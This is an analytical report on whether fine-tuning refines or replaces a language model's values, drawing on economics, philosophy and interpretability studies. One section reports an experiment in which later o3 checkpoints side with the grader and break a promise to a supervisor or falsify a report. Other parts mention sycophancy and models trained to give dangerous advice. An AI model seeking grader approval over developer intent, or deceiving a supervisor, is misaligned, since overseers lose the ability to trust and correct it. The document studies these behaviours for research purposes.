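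These side effects are hard to attribute to training, because the models also had a system prompt telling them to express the target value. The prompt accounted for most of the increase in models that developers had already trained as assistants. Mistral's assistant model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its answers at first, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone, and 48.8% with both. Training alone had a larger effect on models with no assistant training, raising the rate for Llama 3.1 from 1.4% to 8.8%. Much of the change in the assistant models may therefore be behavior that an instruction can turn on and off.

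The labels are uncertain as well. Human annotators found the target value in about 77% of the responses they checked, but in only 38% of those labeled as empathy. The same labeling method selected the training data and scored the results, so if it tends to apply "justice" and "fairness" to the same passages, a model trained toward justice will appear to have gained fairness too.

### Fixed tastes and changed circumstances

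Economists can explain changed choices without changed values. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose treating people's tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. When behavior changes, the economist should look for a change in prices, incomes or skills.

One of Stigler and Becker's examples is a person who comes to love good music by listening to it. They explain this without the obvious assumption that the person's taste changed. In their model, the person has a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation they enjoy and Z is everything else. The person produces appreciation using listening time and a stock of skill that grows with past listening. As the skill grows, each hour of listening yields more appreciation, so the person consumes more of it.

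The candid assistant fits this pattern easily. Fine-tuning may have made it better at objecting in ways that help users, which would make objecting a better way to serve the same end.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They want economists to judge it by whether it produces better explanations than the alternative. They argue that assuming stable tastes keeps economists looking for causes when an appeal to changed tastes would end the inquiry too early.

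The philosopher Richard Bradley examines this thesis in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), using three models that differ in what they allow to change. In classical conditioning, only the agent's information changes. Jeffrey conditioning also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change. Only generalized conditioning allows its fundamental desires to change as well.

Any of three changes could explain why the assistant now objects to the restaurant plan. It may have learned how many restaurants close in their first year. Training may have made it more pessimistic about business plans in general, before it sees any details. Or it may now care more about users' savings and less about their enjoyment of the conversation. The first two explanations fit refinement because they leave its fundamental desires unchanged. The third could be replacement, although a small shift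 in weight between two existing concerns might still count as refinement.

### The case for real changes in values

Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* (2023) that people's fundamental preferences sometimes change. They call a preference *derived* if it depends on other preferences together with beliefs. For example, the wish for Ammann's yellow box depended on the belief that it held chocolates, and vanished when that belief did. A preference is *fundamental* if no other preference grounds or justifies it.

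Information can also change a fundamental preference. In one of their examples, an outgoing person gets a letter saying that a loved one has died, and loses all interest in social events. The news changes the person, rather than combining with some deeper preference to justify staying at home. So even if a fine-tuning dataset contains only true statements about the world, we can't conclude that training changed only the model's beliefs.

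Strohmaier and Messerli argue against Stigler and Becker that some causes plainly act on whatever produces preferences. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, and it would be surprising if this never altered what a person fundamentally wants. They also object that, to explain addiction with fixed tastes, Stigler and Becker have to introduce a hidden good called "euphoria" and make assumptions about the demand for it. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's reply that such assumptions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they are meant to replace. Dietrich and List (2011) similarly object in *A model of non-informational preference change* that the standard model cannot account for changes that come from experience rather than from learning information.

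Fine-tuning alters a language model's weights directly, but those weights hold what the model has learned about the world as well as its values. We can't tell just from knowing that training changed the weights whether it changed the model's beliefs, its values or both. The direct change therefore doesn't strengthen the argument from causes, though it may seem to.

The argument from extra assumptions is more useful here. Suppose we can explain the assistant's behavior by a constant concern for users only if we also assume that it holds one special belief about entrepreneurs, another about students and a third about grieving users, with no independent evidence for any of them. A change in values would then be the simpler explanation. Strohmaier and Messerli, however, assume that preferences are mental states that cause choices, which is more than this report's definition of a value requires.

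### Separating goals from planning

Simplicity can only go so far, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show with a mathematical argument. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the agent wants them, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner includes all of the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, then a pair fits the agent when

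p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. More observations would not help identify the agent's reward function, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

This applies to a model whose policy is π₀ before training and π₁ after. For any reward function, one planner turns it into π₀ and another turns it into π₁, so one can always say that the model's goals stayed the same and only its planning changed. One can also keep the planner fixed and put the whole change into the reward function. This works with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, if the reward before and after training is 1 for whatever the model actually does at that stage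 and 0 for everything else.

Most of these descriptions are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler ones won't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Any description that fits the agent must contain enough information to reproduce its behavior, which sets a rough minimum length. Some absurd descriptions are close to this minimum, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and simply behaves as it does, and one in which its only goal is to do exactly what it does. They argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible description will be longer because it has to specify much more about the agent's goals and biases.

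Simplicity also gives little reason to prefer one account of an agent's values over the opposite account. An agent that pursues R with planner p behaves the same as an agent that wants the opposite, −R, and has a planner that gets everything backwards. The second description is longer only by the two reversals. So describing an assistant as wanting to harm its users and always failing is almost as simple as describing it as caring about them and helping them competently.

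The argument depends on the programming language used to measure length, since someone could design a language that makes the sensible account very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

They do not conclude that judging goals is hopeless. People do it constantly and often agree, and they take this agreement as evidence that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a sensible goal or a rational mistake. Observers cannot get these assumptions from behavior alone. Stigler and Becker make one when they hold tastes fixed. An observer who assumes that a model plans equally well before and after training makes another, and will tend to see changed values where Stigler and Becker would see changed skills. This leaves open whether anything makes one of these assumptions correct.

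### A new belief or a new value

A small example shows what this kind of assumption can do. Suppose a model calculates the expected harm of a request by multiplying the probability of harm by the weight it puts on harm, and helps only if the result is less than the benefit, which is set at 1.

Suppose that before training, a model estimates that a certain type of request has a 0.2 probability of causing harm, and its weight on harm is 10. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it refuses. After training, it helps. Its probability estimate may have fallen to 0.05, which gives 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Or the estimate may still be 0.2 but its weight on harm may have fallen to 4, which gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The same switch from refusing to helping could therefore come from a change in the model's beliefs or in its values.

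Researchers could tell them apart by stating a probability of harm in the request and varying that probability. If the model uses the stated figure, its own earlier estimate no longer matters.

| Stated probability of harm | Before training (weight 10) | After training: new belief (weight 10) | After training: new value (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0: refuses | 0.5: helps | 0.8: helps |
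| 0.05 | 0.5: helps | 0.5: helps | 0.2: helps |
| 0.15 | 1.5: refuses | 1.5: refuses | 0.6: helps |
| 0.30 | 3.0: refuses | 3.0: refuses | 1.2: refuses |

The two trained models differ when the stated probability is 0.15, where only the one with a new value still helps. In general, a model stops helping when the probability reaches 1 divided by its weight on harm. That threshold is 0.1 for the original model and for the one with a new belief, but 0.25 for the one with a new value.

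The test assumes that the model uses the stated probability. If it instead averages that figure with its own estimate, the original model would refuse at every stated probability. Even at a stated probability of zero, the average would be 0.1, and 0.1 × 10 is not below 1. The model with the new belief would help whenever the stated probability was below 0.15. Its weight on harm would still be 10, but a researcher who assumed it used the stated figures would calculate a weight of 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, and wrongly conclude that its values had changed.

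Researchers can partly check this assumption by testing whether the model uses stated probabilities correctly in choices with no moral stakes. Some models will fail this test, just as Qwen3-4B failed to use a stated deadline. If a model refuses every request that mentions harm, whatever the stated probability, researchers cannot infer from its refusals how much weight it gives to harm.

The test also measures only the ratio between the weight on harm and the benefit. If the weight on harm stays at 10 and the benefit rises from 1 to 2.5, the model again stops helping at 0.25. It would then care more about being useful and just as much about harm.

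The weight itself can also depend on a belief. Suppose training changes the model's estimate of the typical injury from a fracture to a bruise. Its weight on "harm" might drop from 10 to 4 even though the weight it gives each kind of injury hasn't changed. Researchers could state the severity too, but they would have to assume that the model accepted that as well.

### Fixing beliefs before observing choices

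Researchers can also change the model's beliefs through training and then observe its choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure *reward-seeking*, defined as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that is trying to satisfy the grader and one that is trying to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

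The researchers fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and papers, that all treat some false claim as true. The documents describe what the grader or another authority prefers but never show an AI system acting on that preference, so the model has no behavior to copy. A model would probably disbelieve many of these claims if they appeared in a prompt. Models that suspect they are being tested may also choose what they think the tester wants, which weakens behavioral evidence in general.

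An early version of the method changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and it failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned from the documents that EU law favored a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must want that style too, and adopted it. Similarly, a model that follows the grader's preferences may believe that it is serving the user.

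The final version sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style *f* and the developer prefers the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use *f*:

R(grader prefers f, developer prefers the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, developer prefers f)

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds to make differences near 0% or 100% easier to see.

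They first tried this method on models they had trained to favor a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to favor users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and EU law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

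Those tests were about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They are evidence about values only if whatever makes a model follow the grader on quotation marks also operates when something important is at stake.

Another experiment tests this more directly. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but breaking the promise is the way to complete its task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

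| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the difference grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

This is the best behavioral answer to the redescription argument. The early and late checkpoints trained on the same documents, so if both absorbed the documents equally well, different beliefs about the grader can't explain why they acted so differently. The change was in how much the grader's approval counts for or against an action, which is a change of value in the sense used here.

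This method depends on assumptions about how the documents affect the model. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or might reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found them inadequate, and the much smaller changes in conflicts without the grader also count against them. But the documents can affect more than the intended belief. In the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents made the model break its promise much less often than it had originally, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The researchers also did not check broadly for other unintended changes by comparing the models before and after this fine-tuning, and all the evidence about change over training comes from a single run.

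The result also doesn't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further modification. In the second case, the model's earlier values could have survived, with approval as a new means of serving them. The experiment rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image description only if we assume that the model uses its beliefs in a roughly sensible way, an assumption most people would readily grant.

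Researchers could adapt the design to the candid assistant. One copy would learn that praise leads users to better decisions and that graders reward objections. The other would learn that objections lead to better decisions and that graders reward praise. Researchers would then show both copies a bad plan. If the assistant's choices depend on what is good for the user, the first copy should praise the plan and the second should object. If they depend on what graders reward, the first should object and the second should praise it. If the assistant values candor for its own sake, both should object.

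If the developers kept a copy from before the fine-tuning, they could run the same test on it. Suppose the old assistant stops praising bad plans once it believes that objections help users, even though it also believes that graders reward praise. Its earlier praise would then seem to have rested on a mistaken belief about how to help, which supports refinement. If it keeps praising them, the result is harder to interpret, because it may never have cared about the user's good, or it may have failed to recall the documents when responding, as happened in some of the tasks Højmark and colleagues used.

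## What do changes inside the network show?

Researchers with copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning can also compare the two networks' internal workings. If an assistant stops praising bad plans but still contains all the information it used when it praised them, training may have changed less than its behavior suggests. The clearest experiments use artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the network had to learn in its original training. These experiments measure grammar rules, languages and beliefs about hidden states, so applying their results to values requires a further assumption.

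### Behavior changes before representations do

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts with one symbol, which a rule expands into two. Each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The grammar has 24 symbols at each level, and in the main experiment each symbol has six alternative rules, like six ways to express one meaning. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the grammar can work out which rules produced a sequence.

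The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. Nothing penalized the other three rules, which stopped appearing in the sequences.

The *generation probe* counts how often the network uses deleted rules in the sequences it generates. The *representation probe* takes a sequence built from kept rules, swaps one expansion for a deleted expansion of the same symbol, and measures how similar the network's internal activity is on the two versions. The similarity is close to 1 if the network still represents the two expansions as synonyms, and falls toward the level for two unrelated symbols if it has lost the deleted rule.

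The network's use of the deleted rules dropped quickly from one half to nearly zero. The similarity stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps before it fell. In the meantime, the network could still use deleted rules that it read. When most of a sequence came from deleted rules, it predicted the last token about as well as possible. But when it was given the first half of a sequence that contained deleted rules, it wrote the second half almost entirely from kept rules.

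The two changes seem to have different causes. A steady push from the training data suppresses the behavior, so the behavior disappears about three times sooner when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is tripled. The representation fades about nine times sooner with the same change, as expected if random noise in the adjustments slowly wears it away. When Luo and colleagues also pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values, the behavior disappeared just as fast, but a strong enough pull kept the representation intact for the whole run.

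The researchers checked the result on real languages with a network of 34 million parameters. They pretrained it on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The network stopped writing French well before step 100. To see whether it still encoded the meaning of French sentences, they compared its activity on coherent and shuffled ones. The two patterns of activity became hard to tell apart only after about 100 steps. When retrained on both languages before that point, the network recovered its French almost at once, but after it, the network recovered much more slowly. English and Turkish gave similar results. In larger models fine-tuned on code formatting, the behavior disappeared before the internal encoding only in some cases.

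In these experiments, the networks could still read French or a deleted rule after losing the tendency to produce it. A value, as defined here, is a tendency, so these results don't show that fine-tuning leaves the old values in place and merely hides them. An assistant that has truly stopped trying to please people may still recognize what would please them, just as the English-only network could still read French for a while.

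The speed at which a network relearns a behavior is also an imperfect test of whether training erased the representation behind it. In the artificial grammar, networks relearned most of the suppressed rules faster than an untrained network could learn them, as long as the representations survived. But longer fine-tuning made relearning slower even when the representations were intact, because there was more suppression to undo. Slow relearning therefore does not show that the representation is gone.

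To apply these results to values, we must assume that a model stores the considerations behind its choices separately from its tendency to act on them, as these networks did with rules. We must also assume that ordinary fine-tuning works like deleting rules. When Luo and colleagues replaced old rules with new ones, the networks went through a different process of forgetting and relearning. Teaching an assistant to raise objections may be more like replacing rules than deleting them.

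### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate three questions about information that a new reward makes irrelevant: whether the network still represents it, whether the network's decisions still depend on it, and how much of the variance in the network's internal activity it accounts for.

Li and colleagues train networks to predict tokens from a process whose hidden state changes over time. To predict well, a network has to track how likely each hidden state is. The state has two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable. At certain points the network chooses a token, and the reward depends only on whether that token's class matches the task variable. Information about the nuisance variable helps the network predict the sequence but does not affect the reward. Some of this information helps predict only later tokens,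 not the next one, and Li and colleagues call this part the next-token-invisible component.

They measure representation by how well a linear formula can recover the information from the network's activity. To measure use, they give the network pairs of histories that match on the task variable but differ on the nuisance variable, and observe how much its choice changes. They report each measure as a ratio to its value in the pretrained network, so 1.00 means no change.

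Training *erases* information if the formula can no longer recover it. It *reroutes* the information if the network still represents it but no longer uses it in the decision. It *rescales* the information if the network still represents and uses it, but the information accounts for less of the variance.

The most useful comparison is between reinforcement learning with an *anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the old model's probabilities, and supervised fine-tuning on a demonstrator's choices. The two methods reached almost the same reward, 0.691 and 0.693.

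| Measure, relative to the pretrained network | Anchored reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Still represented: next-token-invisible component | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Still used in the decision | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Share of activation variance | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The two methods had similar effects on reward but changed the network differently. Anchored training left the network's decisions as dependent on the nuisance information as before, while supervised fine-tuning mostly removed that dependence. Most of the information remained in the network even after supervised fine-tuning, with a representation score of 0.98 for the part that affects the next token.

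Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method selects among equally good answers. Anchored training follows the old model's preferences, while supervised fine-tuning follows the demonstrator's choices, which in this case did not depend on the nuisance variable.

To actually erase the next-token-invisible component, the researchers had to train ten times longer than usual with strong weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks all the weights. With supervised fine-tuning under these conditions, the component's representation score was 0.69 at 10,000 steps, 0.30 at 30,000 and 0.001 at 50,000. An anchored network still scored 0.64 under the same conditions.

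These are beliefs about an artificial process. To apply the results to the candid assistant, one has to assume that something like concern for a grieving user could be the nuisance variable, which the old model took into account and the new reward ignores. In that case, after supervised fine-tuning, the assistant could still be able to tell that a user is grieving, but the user's grief would hardly affect its advice. The result also depends on who wrote the training examples. If they had been gentler with grieving users, supervised fine-tuning would have taught the assistant to be gentler too.

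### What a change in geometry shows

Variance is the least informative of the three measures, as a small example shows. Suppose a decision depends on 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are unrelated internal quantities that each have a variance of 1. Now shrink *b* to a tenth of its size and multiply its coefficient by ten:

2*a* + 30 × (*b*/10) = 2*a* + 3*b*

Every decision stays the same, and *b* is just as easy to calculate from the network's activity, but *b*'s share of the variance drops from 50% to about 1%.

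Li and colleagues prove this in general. If *x* is the activity in one layer and *g* is everything the network does with it afterwards, an invertible matrix *G* can change *x* to *Gx* as long as the later layers begin by undoing the change:

g(G⁻¹(Gx)) = g(x)

The network computes the same function, but the covariance of its activity changes from Σ to GΣGᵀ. The researchers also did this to a trained network, shrinking the nuisance information to a tenth of its size and adjusting the later computation to compensate. The nuisance information's share of the variance fell by a factor of 20 to 100, but neither the representation nor its effect on decisions changed.

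Low variance still matters for later training. Li and colleagues froze their networks and trained a new output layer on a task that needed the nuisance variable. This took 154 to 244 steps on the pretrained network and 233 to 432 after anchored training. After supervised fine-tuning, 2,000 steps were not enough. A developer trying to restore an old disposition might find that the network still contains the information but that a short round of training cannot use it.

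The same problem affects claims about whether training "rewrites" a model. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two behaviors in 23 models: repetition and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each behavior, they identified the neurons most associated with it and found a few directions that captured most of the variation in those neurons' activity. They tracked these directions through controlled training runs. Supervised fine-tuning moved the directions substantially, which the researchers call rewriting. Training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often the model entered the associated states, or how strongly those states affected its output, which the researchers call reweighting.

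Rewriting doesn't necessarily mean replacement, nor reweighting refinement, although sycophancy's closeness to the old assistant's wish to please suggests that reading. Li and colleagues object that measurements of this kind can't show what sort of information has changed. In their anchored networks, the directions that carried the nuisance information rotated by 20 to 77 degrees, and a formula fitted to the old network stopped working, but a formula fitted to the new network showed that the information was still there and still in use. Wang and colleagues also intervene on the directions they find, which gives better evidence about use than the geometry alone. Even so, a model could act on an old value through rewritten internal computations, and a change of weighting could be enough to make a different value guide its behavior.

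### The anchored optimum

Anchored training has a precise mathematical description, which makes it the best candidate for a formal definition of refinement. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger β means a stronger anchor. The best possible result is

new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(reward of x / β) / Z

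where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the old model gives three replies with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Multiplying the first two probabilities by exp(2), or about 7.39, and the third by 1 gives 4.43, 2.22 and 0.1, which add up to 6.75. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. The model now rarely gives the unrewarded reply, but it is still twice as likely to give the first reply as the second.

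For any two replies, Z cancels out:

new ratio = old ratio × exp(difference in reward / β)

When two replies have the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the old ratio survives, whatever the value of β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or to split it among outputs that tie for the highest score. The penalty preserves the old model's preferences, and the reward adjusts them.

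### Whether a preserved ratio is refinement

This fits the definition of refinement well, because the reward determines some choices and the old preferences remain where the reward does not distinguish between options. Li and colleagues also show that if two situations differ only in ways that do not affect the reward, the difference has exactly the same effect on the new model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities) as it had on the old model's. For values, this means that a consideration unrelated to the reward counts as much as it did before training.

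But a consideration can count as much as before and make almost no practical difference. Suppose the old assistant was equally likely to be blunt or gentle with an ordinary user, and the odds of bluntness were a third as high with a grieving user. Training then gives a blunt reply one more point of reward than a gentle one, with β at 0.1. This multiplies the odds of bluntness by about 22,000 in both cases. Grief still lowers the odds by a factor of three, but the assistant is now blunt with ordinary users 99.995% of the time and with grieving users 99.986% of the time.

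A more serious objection is that the formula doesn't limit how much the model can change when rewards differ. If the old model was honest 90% of the time and flattered 10% of the time, training with one extra point of reward for flattery and β at 0.25 produces a model that flatters about 86% of the time. Mathematically, this is as much a Bayesian update as training for honesty would be, and the "evidence" is only the developers' choice of what to reward.

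A suitable reward can turn the old model into almost any other, except that the new model cannot give replies to which the old one assigned zero probability. If the reward for each reply is β × log(target probability / old probability), the formula gives exactly the target probabilities. So calling a new model an anchored update of an old one means little unless the reward is specified independently. Even then, the preserved ratios show that training kept the preferences the reward did not touch, but not that those preferences were the important ones.

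The ratio also stays the same only when the two rewards are exactly equal. Suppose the second reply in the earlier example earned 1.1 instead of 1. With β at 0.5, the model would still prefer the first reply, by about 1.6 to 1, but with β at 0.04, it would prefer the second by about 6 to 1. Learned reward models rarely give two different replies the same score, so small and possibly meaningless differences can reverse an old preference when the anchor is weak.

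The guarantee applies to whole replies but not to their qualities, such as warmth. Suppose that in the original example the first and third replies are warm and the second is cold. Although nobody rewarded coldness, training lowers the ratio of warm to cold replies from 2.33 to 2.05.

Finally, real training may not reach the optimum. In the networks of Li and colleagues, training came close when β was 0.04 or more. With one widely used method, the old ratios stopped holding at some β between 0.02 and 0.003. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a model cannot represent the ideal probabilities exactly, training with a weak anchor pushes it toward a narrow set of correct answers, even when that moves it further from the old model.

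A strong penalty for moving away from the original model can hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.3. On one task, this model found a correct answer within eight attempts 82.5% of the time, slightly more than the 79.7% for a method that replays earlier solutions. On a mathematical task, it succeeded only 20.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the replay method. The penalty may also be unnecessary for staying close to the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training with an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training early at the same distance from the starting point.

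According to Li and colleagues, most current training recipes have no anchor. In their small networks, training without an anchor usually led the model to choose the same token from each class regardless of the history. That token matched the old model's average preference in only five of nine cases. In two Qwen3 models that learned a similar task from examples in the prompt, the old preferences became 10 to 20 times stronger in log-odds. A tenfold increase in log-odds turns a preference of 2 to 1 into one of about 1,000 to 1. This change fails the ratio test, but it doesn't reverse any preference, and making an old preference more definite is part of what refinement means. The ratio test therefore excludes some changes that might reasonably count as refinement and allows others, such as the switch to flattery, that clearly should not count.

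### Features that only look new

The experiments so far track information that researchers had identified in advance. With a real assistant, researchers usually have to discover what changed. One common tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or *feature*, is a direction in the activity and ideally corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Python programming.

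A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for two models. For any piece of text, it assigns each feature a single strength shared by both models, but it learns a separate vector for each model to represent that feature. If a feature's vector has a length near zero for the base model but not for the chat model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. A natural interpretation is that fine-tuning created it.

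Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this reading was often wrong. They trained a standard crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and it labeled 3,176 features as chat-only. Most of these labels came from the penalty that crosscoders use to keep their descriptions short. For a feature with strength f, the penalty is

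f × (length of base vector + length of chat vector)

This creates two kinds of error. In the first, a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The crosscoder may shrink the feature's base vector to zero because doing so lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. The feature then looks new when it has only become stronger. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

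The other error, *latent decoupling*, splits one shared concept into separate entries. If both vectors have length 1, the penalty for a shared feature is f × (1 + 1) = 2f. The penalty for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that represent the same concept is f + f, which is also 2f. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared version, a concept present in both models can appear to have been removed and replaced. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction. In the candor example, such a pair could make it look as if a new concern for users had replaced an old one.

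To detect these errors, the researchers measured how well each chat-only feature could explain the base model's activity. A truly chat-specific feature should explain almost none of it. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features and does not penalize vector length. Most of its chat-only features passed the test. One responds when the user says something false, and several relate to refusal.

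Adding features to the base model's activity made it behave more like the chat model, which shows that the features affect behavior. For the first few tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap between the two models, and the less specific half closed 6%. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even this improved method cannot show whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed when an old one becomes active, which is the distinction that matters most for the question of refinement or replacement.

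### Old features in new situations

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance the autoencoders left unexplained rose by about 5% when the researchers switched from web text to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model. The base models' features therefore still described most of the activity in the chat models.

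In their main case study, the researchers looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that responded more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. They selected the top 64 in the chat model and the top 64 in the base model, and only five were on both lists. They then combined the features from each list to approximate the direction in the chat model's activity that controls refusal.

The combination from the chat model was only a rough match (cosine similarity 0.51), but removing it from the chat model's activity cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The features from the base model's list had much weaker effects. All 128 selections came from a dictionary trained only on the base model, so the researchers conclude that the chat model refuses by using features the base model already had in new situations.

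This supports continuity in the model's concepts, but the method favors that conclusion. A dictionary made from the base model can describe the chat model only in terms of old features. Anything new ends up in the unexplained remainder, which can have a large effect on behavior even when it is small. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) makes use of one advantage of a fixed dictionary, which is that any difference in its readings must come from the model. But such a difference may mean only that the model now encodes the same information in another way, as the rotated directions in the anchored networks showed.

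Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, deal with the opposite risk of missing a real change. Narrow fine-tuning may alter only a few features that are rarely active. An ordinary crosscoder has a limited number of features to use at a time and spends them on what is common to both models. The Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for features that may differ, and it adds a loss term that rewards accurate prediction of the difference between the two models:

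loss = ‖actual difference − predicted difference‖²

Shared features cannot contribute to this prediction. The researchers tested the method on ten models that others had trained to behave in particular ways, such as repeating false claims or giving dangerous advice. The method found relevant features in all ten, while the best of the older crosscoders found them in six. When the researchers compared two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to detect differences where none exist.

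The researchers then added the features they had found to the original models, which had never had the narrow training. One original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the feature added. Others began to give harmful advice. This suggests that the mechanism for the behavior already existed and that fine-tuning activated it.

The original models did not necessarily have the corresponding values already, just as an actor does not necessarily share the values of a role. In the case of a planted preference for cats, adding the feature to the original model produced affection for cats, dogs and elephants alike, so that model had a general capacity for affection toward animals but no specific preference for cats.

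### From a representation to a value

Two models can represent the same thing and have opposite attitudes toward it. For example, an honest assistant and a deceptive one both need to represent whether a statement is true. Han and colleagues even found that a model uses some of the same internal directions to express a value whether or not it has been instructed to.

Some evidence suggests that a model's representations of values are connected to its behavior. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies 66 values that developers train models to follow. It uses a model's internal activity while the model applies each value to predict how training on one value will change behavior related to the others. These predictions were significantly better than those based on written descriptions of the values. This could help developers anticipate side effects, but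 good predictions don't establish that the representations cause the behavior. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which studies how models represent moral, economic and grammatical goodness, leaves the connection between these representations and the models' choices to future work.

In the candor example, the assistant's representation of user welfare survived fine-tuning but had less influence on its decisions. Li and colleagues would describe this as partial rerouting. The loss of influence is better evidence about the value than the survival of the representation. If user welfare no longer affected any of the assistant's choices, the assistant would not value it in the sense used here, even if researchers could still easily find the representation in the network.

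Showing that a piece of information affects none of a network's outputs would be difficult. After supervised fine-tuning, the rewarded choices in Li and colleagues' networks were 15% as sensitive to the nuisance information as before, but their ordinary predictions were 56% as sensitive. An assistant might similarly ignore a user's welfare when commenting on business plans but consider it when answering medical questions.

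Researchers could test whether an assistant's internal pattern for user welfare affects its advice by giving it pairs of requests that differ only in what the user stands to lose, such as all their savings or a small part of them. They could also copy the pattern from one case to the other and see whether the advice changes. If the pattern is there but the advice never changes, the assistant has the information and does not act on it. If the advice does change, the direction matters, because an assistant that wanted to exploit its users would also pay attention to how much money they had. Stronger warnings when users have more to lose would be evidence of care.

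## What does the model's own account show?

Asking the assistant about its values takes much less effort than running any of these experiments. Someone could ask whether it values honesty, whether it would praise a bad restaurant plan, or whether it cared about honesty before the latest fine-tuning. These questions are about its present values, future conduct and past values, and some of the answers are easier to check than others.

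Researchers can check a model's prediction about its own behavior by putting it in the situation and seeing what it does, so most of the evidence is about these predictions. They can check a model's statement about its present values only indirectly, by assuming that a model that values something will act on it at least some of the time. Statements about its past values bear most directly on whether training refined or replaced them, but are the hardest to check.

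### Consistent answers that don't match behavior

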